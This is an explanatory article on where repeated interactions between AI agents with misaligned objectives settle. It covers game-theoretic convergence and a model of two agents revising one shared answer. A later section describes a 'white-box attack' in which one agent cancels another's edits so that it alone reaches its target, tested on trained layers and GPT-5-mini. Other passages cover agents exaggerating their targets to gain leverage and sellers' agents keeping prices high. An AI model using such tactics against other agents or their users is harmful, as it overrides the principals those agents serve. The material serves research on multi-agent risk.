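# What repeated exchanges between AI agents with conflicting objectives lead to

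## What does it mean for agents with different goals to converge?

An AI agent is an AI system that observes an environment and acts in it, usually in pursuit of some goal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly this definition, which also covers chess programs and self-driving cars. Most current interest is in language model agents, which combine a large language model with software that gives it tools, a memory and a way to exchange messages. People and companies have begun to use these agents for work that involves dealing with other agents, such as buying, pricing, negotiating and scheduling. The agents often have different goals because they act for different people or carry out different tasks, and they usually meet more than once. Researchers study where these repeated exchanges lead. Two agents may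 reach a compromise or a stand-off that neither has reason to leave, or one may get everything it wanted. They may also keep changing their positions without ever settling.

### Objectives, shared and otherwise

An agent's objective is the standard by which results count as better or worse for it. In the theory, this is either a payoff, which is a number the agent tries to raise, or a target, which is a point it tries to approach. Two agents have misaligned objectives when their standards differ, in part or completely. Whether either agent serves human values is a separate matter. Two assistants can each serve their own users faithfully and still conflict because both users want the last seat on the same flight. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point for AI safety that aligning each agent with its principal (the person or body it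 acts for) does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

Agents' objectives can range from identical to directly opposed. In what game theorists call common-interest games, the agents have identical preferences over outcomes, like teammates who win or lose together. Two agents that each want to win the same prize do not qualify, because each prefers a different outcome. In constant-sum games, such as chess, one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Everything in between is called mixed-motive, and Hammond and colleagues expect these cases to be by far the most common in practice.

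Shared objectives do not guarantee a good result either. The same researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 on driving conventions, one on the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian rule of pulling left. Both models aimed to clear the road, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the specialised training. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination and reserve "conflict" for failures between agents whose objectives differ.

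Misalignment also varies by subject. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines a population's misalignment on one problem area as the probability that two agents drawn at random hold incompatible goals there. For a single pair, this is the probability that their goals conflict. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent disagree totally about price and agree totally about the delivery date. Their scores are 1 and 0, and if both matters carry full weight for both agents, the overall score is the average, 0.5. If price matters only a quarter as much to the buyer's agent, the model multiplies the price score by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5, and the overall score drops to 0.25. The score describes only the starting position and doesn't account for moves or rounds, so two pairs with the same score can reach quite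 different outcomes.

### Three kinds of exchange

Much depends on what the agents are jointly doing, and in particular on who controls the result.

In one kind of exchange, both agents revise a single shared answer, as when two lawyers' assistants pass a contract draft back and forth. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) models this with two agents that take turns, each moving the other's latest version one step towards its own target. The objective gap, written Δ, is the vector from one target to the other. An agent's plateau error is how far it remains from its own target once the exchange has settled.

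In another kind of exchange, each agent chooses its own action, and the combination determines what both receive. Pricing, bidding and most of the games studied in game theory work this way. Each agent controls its own action but can only influence the other's.

In the remaining kind of exchange, an agent that knows something sends messages, and another agent reads them and decides what to do. The sender can influence the outcome only through what the receiver believes. Much of the theory concerns cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice to send, bind no one and cannot be verified.

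Real deployments mix these settings. For example, two purchasing agents may exchange messages for an hour and then each submit a bid. The distinction still matters because the same degree of misalignment can have different effects in each setting. When Cosentino and colleagues gave their agents almost exactly opposite targets, the shared answer still settled at a point that satisfied neither agent. When agents choose separate actions and their goals are purely opposed, their choices often never settle, as a coin game below illustrates.

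### One round, many rounds

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of agents choosing separate actions. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

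A best response is a strategy that gives an agent the highest payoff available against what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every agent is playing a best response, so no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Researchers often allow a small tolerance by using an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by switching.

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore agent 1's best response in both cases. Randomising does not change this. If agent 2 cooperates with probability q, agent 1 averages 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q by defecting and 3q by cooperating, and the difference, 1 + q, is positive for every q. The same reasoning applies to agent 2, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, even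 though each agent gets 1 from it and would get 3 from mutual cooperation.

A stage game is one such round. In a repeated game, agents play the same stage game many times and remember what happened before. A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. "Copy whatever the other agent did last time" and "always defect" are two such rules.

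Comparing strategies over many rounds requires knowing how much later rounds count. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). This is 30 when δ is 0.9 and 3.75 when δ is 0.2. Multiplying the sum by (1 − δ), a common convention, puts it back on the scale of a single round, so a steady 3 is worth 3. The discount factor can also represent the probability that the game continues for another round.

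Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when the game is repeated. An agent that cooperates against one that always defects loses 1 and gains nothing later, so two agents that always defect have no reason to change. But when δ is high enough, repetition adds many other equilibria, some of them cooperative. This result is known as the folk theorem.

None of this explains how agents would find an equilibrium, and real agents seldom start in one. Some adapt through training, which changes the model's weights between rounds. Language model agents can also adapt through in-context learning, in which they learn from the prompt or the record of past rounds while their weights stay fixed.

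Many experiments use self-play, in which copies of one model or algorithm play each other. These copies can still have conflicting objectives. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each copy tries to maximize only its own payoff, so it has an incentive to defect even though the other player runs the same code.

### Four senses of "converge"

Researchers use "converge" to mean at least four different things, and a claim that is true in one sense can be false in another.

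In the most demanding everyday sense, agents converge when the state they are changing stops moving. Suppose two agents take turns revising a shared number, one with a target of 0 and the other with a target of 10, and each moves the number a tenth of the remaining distance to its target. After enough turns, the number alternates between about 4.74 after the first agent's turn and about 5.26 after the second's. The gap between these two values shrinks if the agents take smaller steps. In learning theory, this sense corresponds to last-iterate convergence, in which the strategies themselves approach an equilibrium.

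However, play can settle without reaching an equilibrium. *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Agent Learning in Games* (2020) treats whether play settles as a question of stability, and whether it settles at an equilibrium as one of rationality. Suppose one agent is programmed to cooperate in every round of the prisoner's dilemma while the other learns. The learner discovers defection and keeps defecting. Play has settled, but not at an equilibrium, because the cooperating agent receives 0 to the learner's 5 and would gain by switching to defection.

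**Only the long-run average settles.** In Matching Pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Under many learning rules, the probability of heads never stops swinging around one half, but its average over time tends to one half, the equilibrium value.

*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) uses this game as a standard example, and its results cover learning rules that shift probability towards actions with better past payoffs. More generally, if both agents in a two-player zero-sum game follow no-regret rules (rules that do about as well as the best fixed action in hindsight), their average strategies approach equilibrium. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) stresses that this does not carry over to day-to-day behaviour, so the average is of little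 use to anyone dealing with the agents on a particular day.

Even the agents' average strategies can fail to converge if their learning steps are too large. *O(1/T) Time-Average Convergence in a Generalization of Multiagent Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that, with small enough steps, the averages converge while the strategies themselves circle the equilibrium. In an example with steps right at the size limit, one agent's average jumps forever between values near 2 and −2.

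Some guarantees fall between convergence in the last round and convergence of the average. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence…*, measure distance from equilibrium by the total the two agents could gain by switching to best responses. Last-iterate convergence requires this gap to shrink in the latest round, random-iterate convergence in a round picked at random, and best-iterate convergence only in the best round so far. For one widely used learning rule in games with two actions each, they proved that the gap in the best round shrinks at a steady rate, while the gap in a typical round can stay large for a very long time. In some of these games, getting the average gap below ε takes a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε. A report that agents "reached equilibrium" at some point in a run may therefore be weak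 evidence of how they usually behaved.

**Play enters a cycle.** Two agents play rock-paper-scissors and take turns switching to whatever beats the other's current choice. If the first starts with rock and the second with paper, the first switches to scissors, then the second switches to rock, and after six switches both are back to their starting choices.

A cycle is a kind of settled behaviour, since an observer who knows it can predict every move. Sometimes its average is also an equilibrium, so this sense can overlap with the previous one. In fictitious play, where each agent best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions, whether the average converges can depend on the length of the cycle. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) explains that a stable cycle through four combinations of actions has an average that converges to a Nash equilibrium. It also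 cites Krishna and Sjöström's theorem that, under continuous-time fictitious play in two-player games with an equilibrium that mixes all actions, the average does not converge if the cycle is longer than four. The actions repeat in the same order, but each stretch of the same action lasts longer than the one before, so the average keeps moving.

**Play stays close to an equilibrium along the path actually taken.** Suppose two delivery robots share one charging bay, one using it on odd rounds and the other on even rounds. Their actions change every round, yet each predicts the other correctly, and neither gains by using the bay out of turn if doing so would end the arrangement.

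Agents with different goals can converge in the sense that their pattern of play and their expectations about it both settle. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, uses this sense for language model agents. The agents must come to forecast correctly what will happen, and must eventually respond almost optimally to those forecasts. From then on, their play resembles a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, under a measure that gives most weight to the next few rounds. The agents may still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. This makes the requirement easier to meet, since agents need not learn about situations that never arise, but it leaves open what happens when an accident or a newcomer disrupts the usual pattern of play. Kang also has to exclude a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors.

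### Settled does not mean good

Every one of these senses concerns whether behaviour has become regular. None of them says who benefits.

One agent may bear the entire loss. The programmed cooperator above receives 0 for as long as the game lasts. In the shared-answer setting, Cosentino and colleagues found conditions under which one agent reaches its target exactly and leaves the other with a permanent error.

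Both agents may lose, as in mutual defection. Economists call an outcome Pareto-inefficient when some alternative would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Hammond and colleagues count any such outcome between agents with mixed motives as conflict, even without an open fight. It can happen inside one organisation. Reid and colleagues describe agents for different business units that compromise to meet a common deadline and reach a position that is poor for everyone, or that quietly loads the work onto one unit.

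The harm may also fall on people outside the exchange. If the players in a prisoner's dilemma are two sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting. Mutual cooperation earns each seller 3, which comes from their customers. Economists call the high price supracompetitive because it is above the one-round Nash equilibrium price. Buyers are better off when both sellers undercut and earn 1 each.

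## Where do two agents end up when they take turns revising one answer?

In Cosentino and colleagues' model of this exchange, the shared answer ends up at a compromise that matches neither agent's target, provided the steps are small enough. Anyone who knows the two prompts and targets can calculate that compromise before the first turn. Each agent in the model is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, with a regression problem to solve in its prompt.

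### One agent working alone

Suppose a prompt lists recent flat sales. For each flat it gives the floor area and the number of rooms, which together form a vector x, and the price y. The price is x · w∗, where w∗ holds a price per square metre and a price per room that the agent has to find. The agent starts from a guess w and improves it by gradient descent, moving the guess a little in whichever direction reduces the prediction errors fastest. One such step replaces w with

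w − η S (w − w∗), where S = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Here n is the number of examples and η is the step size. The agent can take the step without knowing w∗, because S w∗ is the average of xᵢyᵢ, and the prompt contains every x and y.

S is the agent's curvature matrix, which sets how strongly the agent corrects the answer in each direction. Floor areas are much larger numbers than room counts, so an error in the price per square metre throws the predictions off much more than an equal error in the price per room, and the agent corrects it much more strongly.

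The claim that a transformer can do this comes from *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025), which studied a single layer of linear self-attention. An attention layer scores every item in the prompt against the latest one and adds up the items in proportion to their scores; the linear version leaves out the usual rescaling of the scores. With the right weights, the score of example i is x_i · w − y_i, which is the error of the current guess w on that example. The layer multiplies each x_i by its error, averages the results, and subtracts η times the average from the guess, which is one gradient step. Earlier guesses in the prompt get a score of zero, so only the latest guess affects the step.

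Such a layer can do no better than a single gradient step if it cannot output intermediate estimates. With only about as many examples as unknowns, this leaves an error that grows with the number of unknowns, d. If the layer can output successive estimates and take them back as input, a number of steps proportional to log d brings the error close to zero. Huang and colleagues also proved that training finds the right weights, but only for an idealised form of training that starts from a convenient point.

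Cosentino and colleagues trained layers of this kind on 100 regression problems with 10 unknowns and 20 examples each. They point out that the network's simplicity matters less than it seems to, because the loss is quadratic and any model that takes gradient steps on it, however complex, performs the same linear update.

### Two agents, one estimate

Now let two trained agents share one estimate. Agent W has the target w∗ and the curvature matrix S_W, and agent U has u∗ and S_U. W goes first, starting from an estimate of zero. Each agent takes the version it has just received and moves it one step towards its own target:

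wₜ₊₁ = uₜ − η S_W (uₜ − w∗)

uₜ₊₁ = wₜ₊₁ − η S_U (wₜ₊₁ − u∗)

In these equations, wₜ is the version W produces in round t and uₜ is U's revision of it. If w∗ and u∗ are the same, the two agents behave like one agent that switches between two sets of examples.

Cosentino and colleagues prove that the exchange has exactly one resting point if each agent pulls at least a little in every direction (so that both matrices are positive definite) and the step size satisfies

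0 < η < min{ 2/λmax(S_W), 2/λmax(S_U) }.

The eigenvalues of a curvature matrix are the strengths of the pull along its main directions, and λmax is the largest of them. If W revises two different drafts, its turn multiplies the difference between them by 1 − ηλ along a direction with pull λ. The condition keeps this factor between −1 and 1, so the difference shrinks. U's turn also shrinks the difference, with its own factors. The two drafts therefore become more alike with each turn, and the exchange ends in the same place whatever estimate it began with.

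The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. If W's pull in some direction is 3 and U's is 1, a step size of 0.7 violates the condition. W's factor is then −1.1, so W working alone would overshoot by more each time. But U's factor is 0.3, so a full round multiplies the difference by −0.33, which still shrinks it. In their experiments, Cosentino and colleagues used η = 0.005, far below the limit of roughly a third for examples like those in the training data.

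### The compromise point

At the resting point the two moves cancel. Adding the two update equations there gives

S_W (u∞ − w∗) + S_U (w∞ − u∗) = 0,

where w∞ and u∞ are the versions that W and U keep producing. These still differ from each other, since W moves the estimate by η S_W (u∞ − w∗) on every turn and U moves it back. The difference vanishes as η goes to zero. Both versions then approach a single point x̄ that satisfies S_W (x̄ − w∗) + S_U (x̄ − u∗) = 0, and solving for it gives

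x̄ = (S_W + S_U)⁻¹ (S_W w∗ + S_U u∗).

This is an average of the two targets, weighted by matrices. If the shared answer is one number and the agents pull with strengths a and b, the average is (a w∗ + b u∗)/(a + b).

The same point minimises the sum of the two agents' losses. W's loss at an estimate x is ½ (x − w∗)ᵀ S_W (x − w∗), half the mean squared error on W's examples, and U's loss has the same form. The gradient of their sum is S_W (x − w∗) + S_U (x − u∗). It is zero only at x̄, and the sum curves upwards in every direction, so x̄ is its only minimum. Moving from x̄ to any other estimate therefore cannot lower one agent's loss without raising the other's. Each agent reduces only its own loss on its turn, without computing the sum or trying to lower it, and the sum falls as a by-product.

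Engineers have long used this procedure deliberately. *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization* (Bertsekas, 2015) traces it to a method that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. One of the paper's examples is a network of sensors that pass an estimate around, each adjusting it to fit its own data, so that no one has to collect all the data in one place. With a constant step size, the estimate ends up cycling through a small loop, settling at a different value after each sensor's turn. The size of the loop is roughly proportional to the step size. Shrinking the step size over time can remove the loop, but it slows progress near the end.

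Bertsekas also observes that far from the minimum, if the separate losses are not too different, a step that reduces one loss goes in roughly the right direction for all of them. Likewise, two agents with different goals who start from a draft they both dislike may look cooperative for many turns, and their conflict shows only after they have made the easy improvements.

### How the loss is divided

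Subtracting each target from x̄ gives the plateau errors. Write S for S_W + S_U and Δ for the objective gap, u∗ − w∗. Then

x̄ − w∗ = S⁻¹ S_U Δ

x̄ − u∗ = −S⁻¹ S_W Δ

and squaring the lengths gives the formulas that Cosentino and colleagues state, each with a correction proportional to η:

‖w∞ − w∗‖² ≈ Δᵀ S_U S⁻² S_U Δ

‖u∞ − u∗‖² ≈ Δᵀ S_W S⁻² S_W Δ

W misses its target by S⁻¹ S_U Δ, which is U's share of the total pull applied to the gap Δ between the two targets. U misses its own target by W's share, S⁻¹ S_W Δ. These two terms add up to Δ, so in the small-step limit at least one agent must finish half the gap or more away from its target. With the curvature matrices fixed, doubling the gap doubles both distances and quadruples the squared errors.

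Suppose w∗ = (0, 0) and u∗ = (1, 1), with S_W = diag(3, 1) and S_U the identity matrix. W pulls three times as hard as U on the first coordinate and equally hard on the second. The sum S is diag(4, 2), and the compromise is (1/4, 1/2). W's squared error is 1/16 + 1/4 = 0.3125, and U's is 9/16 + 1/4 = 0.8125. U's error is larger only because W pulls harder on the first coordinate.

At η = 0.1, the estimate alternates between about (0.19, 0.47) after W's turn and (0.27, 0.53) after U's, so whoever moves last gets a slightly better result. At η = 0.005, the value used in the experiments, the two estimates are within 0.004 of each other on each coordinate.

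A compromise that minimises the summed losses can still be a poor one by distance, which is how Cosentino and colleagues report the errors. The point (1/4, 1/2) lies off the straight line between the two targets. Moving to (3/8, 3/8), which is on that line, brings the estimate closer to both of them:

| Estimate | W's squared distance | U's squared distance | W's loss | U's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
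| (1/4, 1/2) | 0.313 | 0.813 | 0.219 | 0.406 |
| (3/8, 3/8) | 0.281 | 0.781 | 0.281 | 0.391 |

W would still resist the move, because its loss weights the first coordinate three times as heavily as the second and would go up. Whether the agents have wasted anything depends on what their users want. The loss is the right measure if the users care about predictions on the examples in the prompt, and in that case nothing is wasted. If they care about getting the weights themselves right, both would be better off at (3/8, 3/8), but the agents will never stay there.

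Cosentino and colleagues write that when both curvature matrices are multiples of the identity, so that each agent pulls equally hard in all directions, both agents end with identical errors. This is true only if the two multiples are equal. Let S_W be a times the identity and S_U be b times the identity. W then ends with an error of b/(a + b) times the gap, and U with an error of a/(a + b) times the gap. If a = 3 and b = 1, W's error is a quarter of the gap and U's is three quarters, so U's squared error is nine times W's.

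The slip matters because it's easy to make one agent pull harder by accident. Doubling every input and output in an agent's examples leaves its target unchanged but quadruples its curvature. In the experiments, the gradient is a sum over examples rather than an average, so including the same examples twice would double the pull. An agent can therefore move the answer closer to its target just because its prompt is longer or uses smaller units of measurement, regardless of the merits of its goal.

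### Simulations, and the angle between targets

The trained agents behaved as the formulas predict. Cosentino and colleagues ran pairs whose targets pointed in nearly the same direction (about 6° apart), at right angles, and in nearly opposite directions (about 174° apart). When the targets nearly matched, both agents' errors fell close to zero, and the 6° difference kept them from reaching it. In the other two cases, both errors leveled off well above zero, at values the researchers had calculated from the prompts and targets alone. Which agent ended closer to its target depended on the prompts.

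To describe how the errors change with the degree of conflict, Cosentino and colleagues use the angle θ between the two target vectors. They divide each agent's error by √(‖w∗‖² + ‖u∗‖²), so that the scale of the targets drops out, and prove that up to a correction proportional to η the result for U lies between

α_U · min{1, √(1 − cos θ)} and β_U · max{1, √(1 − cos θ)}.

The constants α_U² and β_U² are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S_W S⁻² S_W, the matrix in U's error formula. They correspond to the directions in which a gap raises U's error least and most. The bounds for W have the same form, with S_U S⁻² S_U as the matrix. The terms in θ come from the length of the gap, since ‖Δ‖² = ‖w∗‖² + ‖u∗‖² − 2‖w∗‖‖u∗‖ cos θ. After the division, the length is √(1 − cos θ) if the targets are equally long, and it approaches 1 if one is much longer.

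For the matrices in the worked example, α_U is 0.5 and β_U is 0.75. U's normalised error therefore lies between 0 and 0.75 when the targets point the same way, between 0.5 and 0.75 when they are at right angles, and between 0.5 and about 1.06 when they are opposite. The upper bound is still 0.75 when the targets point the same way because their lengths can be very different.

Both bounds rise with the angle, and so did the errors in a plot of 1,000 interactions between trained agents. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the normalised errors never fall as the angle grows. The bounds don't imply this, because a quantity can fall while staying between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. For example, let S_W = diag(9, 1) and S_U = diag(1, 9), so that W puts most of its weight on the first coordinate and U on the second, and let w∗ = (0, 1). If u∗ is (1, 0), at right angles to w∗, the gap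 is (1, −1). U's error is nine tenths of the gap on the first coordinate and one tenth on the second, so its squared error is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If u∗ is instead (0, −1), directly opposite w∗, the whole gap of 2 is on the second coordinate, where U has more weight, and U's squared error falls to 0.2² = 0.04.

U gains from the sharper conflict because the two agents now disagree about something that U pulls on strongly and W barely pulls on. The same change raises W's squared error from 0.82 to 3.24.

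The claim does hold if both matrices are multiples of the identity and the targets keep their lengths, because each error is then a fixed fraction of a gap that widens with the angle. It also holds on average when the gap points in a random direction, which probably explains the upward trend in the simulations. For a particular pair of agents, the angle can also be misleading because it depends on where the origin is. The targets (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding 10 to every coordinate reduces the angle to about 5° without changing the gap or either plateau error. Predicting where a given pair will end up requires the gap itself and the two curvature matrices.

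### Beyond regression

Cosentino and colleagues say their results don't directly explain how language model agents work together on open-ended reasoning, writing or code, but they suggest a way to extend the results. A language model represents each token of its prompt as a vector, and one could build a curvature matrix from those vectors. A prompt full of legal text would then emphasise different directions from one full of arithmetic. They leave this hypothesis for others to test.

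They did run GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in place of the trained layers to study the one-sided outcomes covered in the next section. In the prompt, they gave it the gradient formula and all the numbers and asked for the resulting vector. Ordinary code then took the step. A general-purpose model can evidently do this arithmetic over many turns, but that gives little reason to think it would pull towards a user's goal with a steady, linear force without being given the formula.

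When an open-ended task has no obvious midpoint, agreement is less certain. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that started from conflicting norms and had ten rounds to agree on a plan. When they could only talk among themselves, some runs stalled at a middling level of agreement. When the researchers added an agent that merged the proposals into a shared summary, scores in all three runs rose quickly in the first two or three rounds and were then mostly 9 or 10, above the threshold of 8. Three runs per condition is very few, but the contrast is plausible given the regression model, where the agents always have a common draft to revise and the average of two drafts is also a valid draft. The summary may have served as a similar common draft for the talking agents.

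Language model agents sometimes compromise between different preferences without being given a formula. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents built on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, most of them with a partner whose prompt described a different attitude to risk. The agents chose among nine locations, and those further out offered more reward but also more danger from a predator. Each agent played first alone and then in a pair, where both members chose a location and were placed at the midpoint of their choices.

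Paired agents tended to move towards each other, and the risk-averse agent moved further. Agents with the risk-seeking prompt had averaged 7.2 alone, and those with the risk-averse prompt 3.1. Pairs with one of each ended at 5.9 on average, above the midpoint of about 5.1. In human pairs doing the same task, the bolder partner tended to move further. People also moved more when they were further from their partner, and they adjusted to the partner's last move. Distance had only a weak effect on the Llama agents, and the partner's last move had no detectable effect.

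This is a lopsided compromise reached without much give and take. Two regression agents also produce one, since neither reacts to whether the other has conceded. But the lopsidedness seems to have a different source. Okada and colleagues found that their agents were more likely to compromise when it raised their rewards, whereas a regression agent's share depends only on the curvature matrices. The study tested only one model, so other models may divide the difference differently.

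### Goals that move and agents that choose

In the model of the compromise point, w∗ and u∗ stay fixed. Letting one of them drift changes the outcome completely. Suppose U's target moves slowly towards whatever the current estimate is, while W's stays put. The exchange can't rest at the old compromise, because U's target would still be moving. It can rest only where the estimate equals U's current target, so that U no longer pulls, and there W must have stopped pulling as well. That leaves only w∗. However slow the drift, W eventually gets everything it wanted. (Cosentino and colleagues also study a helper that resets its own target every turn for the other agent's benefit.)

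Language model agents may well drift in this way. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, simulated networks of 50 agents discussing gun control or abortion. Some agents followed a numerical rule much like the one above, with a quadratic pull towards their own original opinion and another towards their neighbours' opinions. The others were instances of the language model Phi-4 that read their neighbours' arguments and wrote replies. The researchers gave every agent one penalty for disagreeing with its neighbours and another for leaving its own starting position. The second penalty was 13 times as high in networks made up entirely of language model agents as in purely numerical ones. Opinions in the language model networks moved closer together largely because the agents gave up their own positions, even though every prompt included the agent's own opening statement.

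The regression agents also have no choice about how hard to pull. Suppose each could pull harder by acting as though its target were further away. In a simple case, the shared answer is one number, W wants 0, U wants 10, and they settle at the midpoint of the targets they act on. If both are sincere, they settle at 5. If U acts as though its target were 20, they settle at 10, which is what U wants. W can bring the result back to 0 by acting as though its target were −20, but then U's best reply is 40, and so on without end. This game has no Nash equilibrium, because each agent can always move the midpoint to its true target, and the midpoint can't be 0 and 10 at once. If the rules confine pretended targets to between −20 and 30, each agent goes to its own extreme and they settle at 5, the same result as if both were sincere. If the limits were uneven, the agent with more room to exaggerate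 would do better.

Some designers deliberately let agents choose how much to yield. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), agents on a power grid have private objectives, such as low cost or resilience, and must agree on a common setting for shared equipment. Each agent can choose anything from not yielding at all to moving all the way to the current consensus. A software tool then finds the concession of that size that least harms the agent's own objective. The designers say that the procedure guarantees convergence. The setting the agents reach depends on how flexible each one is, and an agent that yields little leaves the others to move further.

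## Can one agent reach its target while the other falls short?

In the shared-answer model, one agent can reach its target exactly if it moves far enough on every turn to undo whatever the other agent has just changed. In the earlier example, W wants the shared number to be 0, U wants it to be 10, and each covers a tenth of its remaining distance per turn. The table shows where the number settles if U covers more and W still covers a tenth.

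| Share of the distance U covers per turn | Answer after W's turn | Answer after U's turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| 50% | 8.18 | 9.09 |
| 90% | 8.90 | 9.89 |
| 100% | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| 110% | 9.08 | 10.09 |

At 100%, U moves the answer to 10 whatever number it receives. W then lowers it to 9, U returns it to 10, and this repeats until the exchange ends. Pulling harder than 100% doesn't help U, because it overshoots its target. The final answer is 10 only if U has the last turn.

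### The condition for one-sided success

Cosentino and colleagues prove a general version of this result. U ends exactly at its target and W does not if and only if

(I − ηS_U) S_W Δ = 0 and (I − ηS_W) Δ ≠ 0.

To see why, suppose the estimate starts at u∗. W's turn shifts it by −ηS_WΔ. U's turn multiplies this offset from u∗ by I − ηS_U, leaving −η(I − ηS_U)S_WΔ. If this is zero, the estimate is back at u∗ and the cycle repeats. After each of W's turns, the estimate misses w∗ by (I − ηS_W)Δ, the part of the gap that W's step did not close. The second condition rules out the case where W also closes the whole gap in one turn, because the estimate would then alternate between the two targets and each agent would reach its own target on its turn.

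In one dimension, where W has pull a and U has pull b, the first condition is (1 − ηb)aΔ = 0. If W's pull is not zero, this requires b = 1/η. The table uses η = 0.1 and a = 1, so U needs a pull of 10.

With more dimensions, U needs full strength only in the direction W pushes. Take the earlier example with w∗ = (0, 0), u∗ = (1, 1) and S_W = diag(3, 1), again at a step size of 0.1. Starting from U's target, W moves the estimate to (0.7, 0.9), a shift along the direction (3, 1). If U pulls along that direction with strength 10, its turn brings the estimate back to (1, 1). A weak pull is enough in the perpendicular direction, because W's turn doesn't move the estimate that way. W's squared error after its own turn is 1.30, compared with about 0.3 when U pulled with strength 1 in every direction.

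This is the extreme case of the curvature weighting that sets the compromise point. At the experiments' step size of 0.005, full strength means a pull of 200. If W's pull is 1, the weighted average puts the answer 200/201 of the way to U's target, so meeting the condition exactly moves it only the remaining half a percent.

The advantage therefore fades smoothly when the condition holds only approximately. Write r for (I − ηS_U)S_WΔ, the part of W's push that U fails to cancel. Cosentino and colleagues show that U's error is at most

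‖(S_U + (I − ηS_U)S_W)⁻¹‖ · ‖r‖,

so halving r halves the bound. In the 90% row of the table, r is 1 and the bound is 1/9.1, or 0.11, which is exactly how far U ends from 10.

Cosentino and colleagues call their construction a white-box attack because U must know W's curvature matrix and target to work out the direction S_WΔ. They consider this realistic, since an attacker might extract or guess another agent's prompt. But U doesn't need this knowledge if it pulls with strength 1/η in every direction. I − ηS_U is then zero, and the first condition holds against any partner. Such an agent discards the draft it receives and writes its own target. The published algorithm comes close to this, because its example value for the other directions is nine tenths of full strength. Unlike an agent that practises extortion in a repeated game, U makes no threats and never reacts to what W does.

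### The test with trained agents and GPT-5-mini

Cosentino and colleagues tried the attack with their trained layers and with GPT-5-mini. U's target was at right angles to W's, a scaled version of it, or its exact opposite. Averaged over 100 runs, U's distance from its target fell quickly to about zero in all three settings, while W's distance from its own target levelled off above zero, at a value that depended on the gap between the two targets. The GPT-5-mini runs varied more in the early steps but ended the same way.

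GPT-5-mini only computed regression gradients from a supplied formula. Each request included the earlier estimates, partly to give the model a chance to filter out the attack, but the model would have had to disobey its instructions to resist U.

### A helper that changes its own target

The same turn-taking can also let W fully reach its target. Suppose U has no fixed target and chooses a new one on each turn to help W. Cosentino and colleagues show that U can then bring the answer to w∗ in a single step, without being told what w∗ is.

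U sees the estimate before and after W's turn. If it also knows W's curvature matrix and the step size, it can solve W's update equation for the target:

w∗ = uₜ + (1/η) S_W⁻¹ (wₜ₊₁ − uₜ).

In the one-number example, U sees W move the answer from 10 to 9 and knows that W always covers a tenth of the remaining distance. The distance must have been 10, so W's target is 0. U now has to move the answer from 9 to 0, but if it also covers only a tenth of the distance per turn, aiming at 0 would take it only to 8.1. U therefore adopts a temporary target of −81, which is 90 away, so a tenth of the distance is the 9 it needs. The same kind of exaggeration let an agent pull a midpoint toward its own target, but here U uses it to benefit W.

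The helper's step resembles Newton's method, which uses curvature to reach the minimum of a quadratic loss in one step. In a test with trained layers, W converged faster over three alternating steps with the helper than alone.

Cosentino and colleagues stress that the helper needs no privileged knowledge of w∗. The helper does work out w∗ for itself, but knowing the curvature and step size lets it calculate w∗ from one observed move. If it wrongly believes that W covers a fifth of the distance per turn, the move from 10 to 9 implies a target of 5, and the helper takes the answer there. Small irregularities in the observed move also matter, because at a step size of 0.005, in a direction where W's pull is 1, the helper multiplies any error in that move by 200.

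A longer record can make up for missing knowledge. If W moves from 10 to 9 and on another occasion from 5 to 4.5, its step shrinks by 0.5 when it starts 5 closer to its target, so each step must cover a tenth of the distance. This is much harder with noisy language model agents. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) studied groups of three agents that diagnosed diseases from symptoms and revised their answers five times. They assumed that a fixed hidden belief, or anchor, pulled on each agent, much as w∗ pulls on W. From a single discussion they could recover only the product of the anchor and the strength of its pull, so they had to combine several discussions to separate the two.

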